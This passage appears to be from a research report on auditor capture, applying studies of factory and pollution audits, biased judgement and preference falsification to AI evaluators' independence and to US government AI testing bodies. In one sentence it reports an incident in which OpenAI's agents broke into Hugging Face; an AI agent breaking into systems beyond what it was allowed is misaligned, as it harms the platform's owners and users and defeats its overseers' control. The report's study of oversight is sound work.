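This is less reassuring for AI evaluators. A rating analyst covers many companies and will work for at most a few of them. Evaluators of the most advanced AI models deal with only a handful of companies, so the company they are testing will often be a possible future employer. The exception in Kempf's data could therefore be the normal situation in AI testing.

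### What changes a factory auditor's count

Clothing and electronics brands pay auditing firms to check whether the factories that supply them use child labour, lock fire exits or underpay workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The study compared audits of the same factory, so a factory that was always dangerous could not distort the results. It also allowed for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

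An average audit recorded 6.5 violations. The table shows how the count changed with the features of the audit.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team is all women, instead of all men | About 6% more |
| The team is mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |
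| The best-trained member has taken one more training course | 2% more |
| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | No clear difference |

Who pays for the audit has a real but modest effect, about half a violation per audit. The make-up of the audit team made nearly as much difference. A low violation count therefore isn't good evidence of capture by itself, because it may mean that the auditors didn't know what to look for, or that women on the factory floor didn't want to talk to men.

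The auditing firm assigned staff mainly by language and availability, which makes the results on teams more believable. The brands usually decided who would pay. The researchers' interviews indicated that a factory's violation record did not influence this choice, but nobody assigned payment at random.

A count of written violations can also miss the worst leniency. Human Rights Watch reports that auditors described requests to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in a separate email rather than in the report. Such an audit might still record six minor violations. Nobody else independently measured conditions at the time of each audit, so Short and colleagues could measure differences between auditors but not how accurate any of them was.

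### The pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, supplied the missing second measurement with an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. They worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors were hired and paid. Since 1996 the state had required yearly audits of plants with high pollution potential. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

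The rules were strict on paper. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, had to renew its certificate every two years, and could lose it for a false report. In practice, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator mostly gave the reports only a cursory review.

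The researchers took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and randomly chose about half for a new system. The experiment covered 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. This covered the full cost of an average audit and left a small profit.
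- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how close an auditor's readings were to the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

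Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't know this might happen, and the results didn't affect their pay.

### Readings just under the limit

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were over it. Back-checks at these plants found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

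Results can cluster below a limit without anyone lying. A plant that wants to save money might clean its emissions just enough to pass, or an industry might have persuaded the regulator to set the limit where most plants already were. But in either case the back-checks would have shown the same clustering, and they did not show it.

Auditors had good reason to report readings just under the limit, because these keep the client out of trouble and probably attract less attention than very low ones. They even reported some clean plants as dirtier than they were, perhaps because properly documenting a very low reading costs more than making up an unremarkable one.

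The plants didn't necessarily have to ask for false readings. Duflo and colleagues point out that an auditor with a reputation for leniency finds clients more easily, so auditors have a reason to be lenient before anyone requests it. But at least some of the auditors went beyond self-coordination and committed fraud, since they sold reports for less than the cost of the tests.

### What the new system changed

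The table compares auditors' readings with the back-checks under each system, across all the pollutants.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Excess share of readings at 75–100% of the limit | 27 percentage points | About 9 percentage points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

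Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at their plants under the new system than at their plants under the old one. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Higher incomes can't explain it either, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better work for all its plants.

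The plants also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 of the 473 plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This is because severe penalties were much more likely for extreme violations. Plants that exceeded the limit by less than half were warned of closure or had their electricity cut off in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for plants at more than ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants the strongest reason to cut pollution. Without any penalties, better audits might not have reduced pollution.

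Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, though the second figure depends on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Testing them separately would have required many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also think that some parts would fail alone. If auditors receive higher pay but nobody checks their work, they can keep the money and go on inventing numbers. Back-checks alone would still let plants choose their auditors, so auditors could still win business by being known as lenient.

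Under the inequality introduced earlier, an evaluator reports a bad finding if qL < rF + H. Random assignment and central payment mostly removed L, because a plant could no longer dismiss an auditor over a harsh report. Back-checks raised r, the chance that someone would discover a false report. Both sides changed at once, so the improvement doesn't show which change mattered more.

There is weaker evidence on the separate parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as accuracy pay began. That suggests the pay had an effect of its own, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised they could be checked there too.

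The old system had already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant and threatened to punish false reports. Fabrication was still widespread while plants chose and paid their auditors and hardly anyone checked the readings. Under the reform, back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over time, and two years was too short to find out whether they would.

### Do auditors believe their own judgements?

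The Gujarat auditors who had been inventing readings must have known they were doing so, but the theory of moral seduction is about auditors who don't notice their own bias. Researchers have tested the theory in the laboratory by asking people for private judgements and paying them to be accurate.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), by Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, describes an experiment in which students received identical information about a fictional company that was up for sale. Each student played the buyer, the seller or an auditor for one of them. The researchers then asked the auditors for a private estimate of the company's true value and promised a reward for coming close to the opinion of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave figures about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors.

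In another experiment, 139 professional auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous cases. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and the rest imagined that an outside party had. Auditors who imagined the company as their client were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts, even though they had no real client and nothing to gain.

A more realistic experiment tested psychologists and psychiatrists who testify in court. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 of these experts to assess the same offenders. Some believed the prosecution had hired them, and others believed the defence had. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. The difference was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires a lot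 of interpretation, than on a scale based mostly on age and criminal record. The scores were not private, so some experts may have knowingly helped their side.

People may also judge evidence with more bias if they know which side they are on before they read it. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. Each student privately predicted what a judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for a close guess. When students knew their side before reading the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,500 higher than those playing the driver. When they learned their side only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. This suggests that much of the bias arose while students were reading and deciding which facts were important.

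These experiments are good evidence that a role can bias a sincere judgement, but much weaker evidence of how large that bias is in real audits. Most participants spent about an hour on an invented or unfamiliar case, with no professional reputation at risk and no colleague to check their work. But they also had no long friendship with a client and no contract to renew, so the bias in real audits could be smaller or larger.

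### Comparing private and public answers

Experiments on preference falsification test for the opposite pattern, in which people know what they think but won't say it. The basic method is to randomly vary whether others will learn someone's answer. The psychologist Solomon Asch used it in the 1950s, when he asked people to judge the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People repeated the group's answer about a third of the time. They made far fewer mistakes when they could write their answers privately, which means that many of them had known the right answer.

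Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin applied the method to politics in *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020). Shortly before the 2016 US election, they asked people in strongly Republican states whether they wanted money sent to an anti-immigration group at no cost to themselves. About 54% agreed when their answer was private, but only 34% did when they thought a researcher might contact them about it. The gap disappeared among people who had first read that Donald Trump was certain to win their state. That information didn't make people more willing to donate in private, so it seems to have changed what they thought they could safely say in public.

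People also misjudge what others privately believe. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home, but greatly underestimated how many of their peers agreed. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. This fits Kuran's account, in which many people stay silent because they underestimate how many others share their view.

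People who fear a government may not answer honestly even when promised anonymity. A list experiment hides each person's answer from the researcher. Half the participants see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive statement. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.7, about 70% agree with the sensitive one.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used list experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of people expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in the list experiments. In Russia in early 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues found that support for Vladimir Putin was less than ten percentage points lower in list experiments than in direct questions. They also warned that the method can produce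 estimates that are too low, because people may lose count or answer carelessly. Fear and popularity can therefore both be strong in the same country, and public statements alone don't show how much of the support is sincere.

These studies measured the attitudes of ordinary people, not experts deciding what to put in a report. The list method would also be hard to use inside a testing institute. With 60 staff and typical variation in their counts, the estimate could easily be wrong by 40 percentage points in either direction. Comparing anonymous and signed assessments of the same model would be more practical. But colleagues in a small institute may recognise each other's arguments, so even anonymous assessments might not be completely frank.

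### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat result depended on pollution being easy to measure twice, since a second team could sample the same pipe ten days later and compare numbers. Some AI tests can be repeated in the same way. If an evaluator reports that a model failed to break into a practice computer network, another team can try the same task, as long as the company gives them the same model version, tools and computing budget. This back-check could reveal that the evaluator fabricated the result or ran the test half-heartedly.

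Many safety judgements can't be checked against such a reading, for example whether a company's safeguards are adequate, or whether a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. Agreement between two evaluators doesn't show that either is right, because they may have trained in the same place and rely on the same company for information. Paying evaluators for accuracy could even make things worse. If they earn more for matching a second opinion, and each expects the other to be lenient, each can expect to earn more by being lenient too.

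The laboratory studies are most relevant to these judgements because bias arises most easily when the evidence is ambiguous. They suggest that an evaluator working as a company's contractor may find its safety argument stronger than a critic would, without noticing the bias.

Almost all the research on auditors concerns dependence on a client rather than on a government. The Gujarat reform worked because the regulator wanted accurate readings, or at least agreed to a system that produced them. A regulator that wanted low readings could have used the same powers to assign friendly auditors, control their pay and choose the back-checkers. So the experiment supports taking these choices away from the audited company, but it doesn't show that it is safe to give them to a government agency.

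The best statistical evidence on governments again comes from a second measurement that officials don't control. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compared countries' reported economic growth with satellite measurements of their lights at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and the paper estimates that they exaggerate growth by as much as 35%. The comparison can't show whether a minister ordered the statisticians to raise the figures or the statisticians guessed what the minister wanted.

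## Interviews, document counts and funding maps from AI oversight

Researchers who study AI oversight have interviewed people who watch the policy process, counted signs of capture in documents and traced who pays the evaluators. These methods can show where an evaluator has a reason to skew a report. Showing that an evaluator did so requires a second measurement, like the Gujarat back-checks, and researchers have no equivalent for AI oversight.

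### What policy experts told interviewers

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews about industry influence on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), probably the first study of its kind. They spoke to congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers in January and February 2024, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The table below gives the six most common answers.

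| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts, or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
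| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and friendly reporters | 7 |

Most interviewees did not believe that industry had captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. The numbers count experts who considered a channel important, so they can't show how often companies used it or whether it worked. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The 15 who named agenda-setting may not have reached that view independently, since policy experts read the same articles and talk to each other.

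The interviews mostly concerned lawmakers, but a few experts talked about the bodies that check AI. One said that auditors attend and speak at the same events as company staff, which probably gives the companies some indirect influence. Another suspected companies of deliberately slowing the work of standards bodies. Nobody said that regulators identified with the AI industry the way Kwak described in finance. That is weak reassurance because in early 2024 no authority in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI.

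### Counts from news articles and registers

In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 patterns of corporate capture from research literature and media reports. They then looked for these patterns in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases.

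The two most common types of case were what Birhane and colleagues call narrative capture and elusion of law. Narrative capture means presenting regulation as unnecessary or obsolete, for example by claiming that it stifles innovation. Elusion of law covers violations and contentious readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

Neither type is good evidence that an overseer changed its behaviour. Someone who says that a rule stifles innovation may believe it, and may be right. A company can break copyright law without influencing the people who enforce it. News coverage of a summit is full of companies' opinions about regulation, so a high count is unsurprising, and there is no comparable count for banking or medicines. The list of patterns may be more useful than the total, because an investigator could use it to decide where to look.

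Public records give firmer numbers on access. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. One of their interviewees said that 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI that year were with industry. These figures don't show who changed their mind, or whether a good argument persuaded them.

The same limit applies to JTC 21, the European committee that writes technical standards for the AI Act. A company that follows these standards can generally presume that it complies with the corresponding parts of the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's then 143 members came from companies or consultancies. This headcount is a poor guide to votes, because the national standards bodies formally approve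 European standards. But members settle much of a standard's content earlier, when they argue over the drafts, and a company that can pay someone to attend every meeting has an advantage there.

### Who tests the models, and who pays

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that carried it out, and then to that organisation's funders. System cards are documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests run on it.

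Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166, or roughly two per card, came from outside. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. The rest of the funding comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is more concentrated than expected by chance.

However, finding more concentration than chance would produce is only weak evidence of influence. Few foundations care about testing advanced AI, so the money would be concentrated even if no funder had tried to influence a result. The count also gives a routine benchmark the same weight as a month-long investigation. Developers write the system cards and decide which outside work to cite, so an evaluator would not appear on the map if a company left out its harsh report. The map also leaves out any funding that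 nobody disclosed.

Even so, the concentration matters, because evaluators that share a funder all have a reason to avoid the same subject.

Evaluators depend on others for more than money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the authority to design a test from control over the resources needed to run it, such as computing power, data, funding and access to the model. The paper examines 12 African evaluation projects, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources, and the documented roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises.

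In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, researchers from Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis, and were credited as co-authors. Singapore and Britain led the exercise and its main testing. The published records don't show that Kenya ran any model, or whether it could have repeated the tests alone.

Adan and colleagues found that projects with authority over design but none over infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because their test of independence includes whether an evaluator can keep working without risk to its access, and an evaluator that controls none of its infrastructure will usually fail that. They also count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, because the funder can't withdraw it at will. That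 is reasonable for deciding who can run a test this year, but it leaves out the evaluator's concern about next year's grant, which is where self-coordination is more likely to begin.

### Shared friends and a shared outlook

A more personal criticism is that evaluators and company researchers share social circles. The main evidence comes from METR, a private evaluator. It disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some company staff.

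Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes this disclosure and respects its candour, but concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally count as conflicted. If METR applied the accountants' rules to its staff, it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

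*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar case against the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and an oil-funded charity paid for the inspectors. He acknowledges that his map of these connections is incomplete, and he used AI extensively to build it. The map also doesn't measure how strong each link is, so a founding donor and a former employee can look much alike.

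Bak-Coleman's second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), is more useful because it gives cases that can be checked. The forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists recusal and pay that depends on results among the subjects the standard covers. But Bak-Coleman points out that the AEF-1 checklist asks only whether evaluators work for the company, or a direct competitor, at the time of the evaluation. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, and could still truthfully answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment.

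In another case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and received credit in a report that evaluated OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not mention the earlier job. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also notes that Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and that OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic kept its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Such a tie could make an evaluator too harsh on OpenAI rather than too lenient.

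None of these cases includes evidence that a finding changed. The job talks are the most worrying because some credit analysts inflated the ratings of the companies they were about to join.

A shared outlook could also affect which risks anyone tests for, even if every test result is accurate. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change what employers did. If evaluators and developers agree that the important danger is a model that helps build weapons, both may sincerely believe that someone else is responsible for dealing with a model that misjudges job applicants.

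### The political attack on evaluators

In September 2026 the same ties became a political issue. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members prioritize preventing catastrophes from advanced AI.

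METR had investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) went much further. The group, which campaigns against online censorship, described AI evaluators as a partisan class posing as neutral experts and compared them to the researchers who had advised social media platforms on disinformation. Its case against METR included the chief executive's past support for open borders and METR's work with RAND, a research organisation that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

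A person's opinion about immigration provides almost no evidence about whether they measured a model correctly. RAND's reliance on federal money is more relevant, but the foundation would still need to show how RAND's funding affects METR's findings.

A more serious version of the criticism came earlier, from a writer who wanted evaluations to succeed. *The AI Eval Political Economy* pointed out that the funders of many prominent evaluators also paid for policy groups that wanted governments to require evaluations. Those groups were in effect campaigning for the income of organisations that shared their funders. Its example was Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft a California AI safety bill and was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sold evaluations. He resolved the conflict, but it had arguably already reduced support for the bill.

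### How evaluators reply

Evaluators have answered some of these charges. METR says it takes no funding from the companies that develop the most advanced models, and its spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the investigation had finished. In an online discussion of *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be disappointing but would not threaten its survival. If this is accurate, Redwood has much less to lose from a harsh report than an evaluator that can't work without a company's invitation.

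According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply more broadly that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well qualified to test their models. This is a good explanation for the ties. Suppose only 50 people can carry out a certain test and 40 of them once worked for a leading developer. An evaluator that hired entirely on skill would then expect four in five of its testers to have worked for one, and that figure would not be evidence of a plot.

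But ties that form innocently can still do harm, as with Moore and colleagues' biased auditors, who had done nothing improper. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of markets for private AI regulators, notes that the people qualified to regulate an industry often come from its networks, which can lead to group-think about the risks. It suggests that many regulators with overlapping duties would resist capture better than one, although its model doesn't test this. Adding regulators would help less than it seems if they all hired from the same 50 people.

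The shortage of skills also justifies only some of the ties between evaluators and developers. An evaluator may need people who have trained large models, and most of those have worked for a developer. It doesn't need to let someone assess a company while discussing a job there, or to share a building with the company's staff. A sensible standard, from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy as quoted by Bak-Coleman, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Evaluators are badly placed to apply this standard to themselves, because their idea of a reasonable outsider probably comes from their own circle of friends.

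Ties to AI companies don't always produce agreement with them. At an AI ethics conference, one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees asked a group of people who were very critical of corporate influence how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had.

### Which way would the bias run?

The two main accusations against evaluators are that they are too friendly with AI companies and that they belong to a movement worried about AI catastrophe. The first problem would probably make an evaluator too lenient about a company's models, while the second would probably make it too alarmed by them. A critic who makes both accusations needs to say which error to look for, because otherwise every report will seem to confirm one of them.

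These claims can be partly reconciled, because an evaluator might exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while trusting one company's staff to handle them. A frightening test result can also benefit a developer by advertising how capable its model is. *The AI Eval Political Economy* argued that developers had used such results to their advantage, and that this had exposed evaluators to suspicion of collaborating with them.

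Researchers could test these predictions by asking evaluators with and without close ties to assess the same model separately, then comparing their findings and the risks they chose to examine. Finding enough qualified people without such ties would be difficult.

### When the accusation is itself a tactic

A company or its allies may also try to avoid regulation by accusing the regulator of serving industry, a tactic some writers call reverse capture. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations for this reason. They also cite a study of Boston, where the claim that regulators had been captured helped justify deregulating the taxi and ride-hailing trade.

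Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry influence would produce weak AI rules or none. Large developers are often accused of wanting strict rules because small competitors couldn't afford to follow them, but only three experts discussed companies using AI policy to hold back competitors. One thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

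*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture to oppose a central government regulator for AI. It argues that AI companies could influence such a regulator, and so could teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups whose livelihoods AI threatens. This is plausible, but private overseers can be captured too, so the risk of capture alone doesn't determine who should oversee AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast and companies know far more than regulators, but it doesn't call all regulation futile.

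A fair response is to hold accusers to the same standard of proof as everyone else and to ask whether their alternative would be less dependent on the AI companies. In September 2026 the White House preferred that the industry find ways to police itself. If the evaluators with ties to effective altruism lost their role and the companies chose their replacements, the replacements might have fewer friends at the companies but would depend on those companies for their jobs.

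The political attack could also cause the problem its critics complain about. Curi described a race to be anointed as the evaluators of AI systems while companies waited for Congress or the White House to act. An evaluator that wants to be chosen and has read what officials dislike about METR has a reason to drop a topic or soften a warning before anyone asks it to.

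## Reports on government AI testing bodies

Government testers are more exposed to officials' wishes than private evaluators are. An administration can rename the US testing centre, CAISI, replace its director and stop its reports without asking Congress. The Trump administration has done all three since 2025. Such changes are not self-coordination if superiors ordered them. Some other changes began as informal requests, and staff may have made at least one without being asked.

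### A centre without a statute

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded the leading AI companies to promise to let the government test new models before release. NIST (2024) traces the US AI Safety Institute to those promises and to Biden's executive order of October 2023. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department's measurement agency and has housed the institute from the start.

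Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the US AI Safety Institute until January 2025, on loan from Stanford at no cost to the government. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he said that Congress never authorised or funded the institute, which ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget. Companies gave it access to their models voluntarily, and he thought they benefited because they could say that someone else had tested their models. Staff had to keep explaining that their narrow tests did not certify a model as safe.

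Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* reported that, before Trump took office, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies pressed lawmakers to make the institute permanent. Congress did not, and in January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order. The staff kept working, but the new administration could change their purpose at any time.

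### The words removed in 2025

In March 2025 NIST sent a new agreement to outside scientists who cooperate with the institute. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them, according to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a Wired report. It asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias" and dropped a mention of tools for labelling synthetic content. In the previous agreement, NIST had encouraged researchers to identify discrimination in models' outputs (Smith, 2025).

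Some of this followed from Trump's January order, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and told officials to revise or rescind work under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. NIST could reasonably have read that as covering fairness research. It is harder to see why NIST had to delete "AI safety", a term that also covers testing whether AI systems could help someone make biological weapons.

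It is unclear who chose the wording. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) describes a presidential directive reaching government scientists and their partners, which suggests that NIST was obeying an order. But the institute's staff also had reason to be nervous. Fortune (2025) had discussed in February whether the institute might be gutted, and Reich worried that cuts to recently hired federal employees might accidentally "disembowel" it. If NIST's managers deleted "AI safety" to protect the institute, they over-complied, but an email from a political appointee dictating the list would rule that out.

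The first renaming leaves less doubt. According to slides that NIST (2025) showed its advisory committee in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it that month "under the direction of President Trump". A few days before the announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) had reported a different name that kept the word "Safety", and a draft press release that left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Somebody then removed the word. The White House may have ordered the change, or somebody may have guessed that the White House would like it, and the final announcement would look the same in both cases.

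NIST later dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium too, and changed the group's scope. FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* describes this as part of a wider shift under Trump. The consortium may simply have followed the centre in making these changes.

### New directors and an end to public reports

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the renamed centre was expected to move from safety towards speeding up AI, but continued to test models. The pressure on it became much more direct in April 2026, when the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Transformer's main funder also pays for AI safety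 work, so the publication is sympathetic to the centre. In May, the Commerce Department deleted without explanation a web section on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

In June officials told the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it reviewed. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the original Wall Street Journal story, which cited unnamed sources. The sources named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction, and described the instruction as a pause while the administration carried out a new executive order. The centre would continue to test models and share results inside the government.

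That executive order, signed on 2 June, required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. A letter from Republican senator Ted Budd, in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), adds that the NSA's director would decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Budd accepted the security concerns but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. His letter refers to "reports" of the instruction, so it isn't independent confirmation.

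Security is a plausible reason for some secrecy. Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers. But this is a better reason to withhold methods than overall results. The British government's testers had published cyber results for the American models GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview only weeks earlier, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports.

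Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

### What the centre still publishes

NIST lists several posts from the centre since June, including assessments of three Chinese models and general guidance on preparing for incidents, but no assessment devoted to an American model. The Associated Press's report in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

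The centre clearly has results for American models, because it uses them as a comparison. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published jointly with the British institute on 23 July, reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that asked for a way to exploit a software flaw, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on 20 on average. These results show that leading American models are much better at hacking than a Chinese one, but the averages don't show which company's model is the most dangerous or whether its safeguards work.

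The choice of what to publish can mislead even when every number in such a report is accurate. This selection also began before June. The model evaluations that NIST lists between the 2025 renaming and the halt are of Chinese models, and the president's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had included a request that the centre publish evaluations of them. So the administration openly requested at least part of the emphasis on China.

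UK AISI, the British institute, provides a partial check on these results. It separately tested GLM-5.2, one of the Chinese models that the American centre assessed, and estimated that it was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. The centre's finding that Chinese models trail was therefore probably not invented to please Washington. UK AISI also found that the gap had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025, which is less flattering to American companies.

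### "Super Intelligence"

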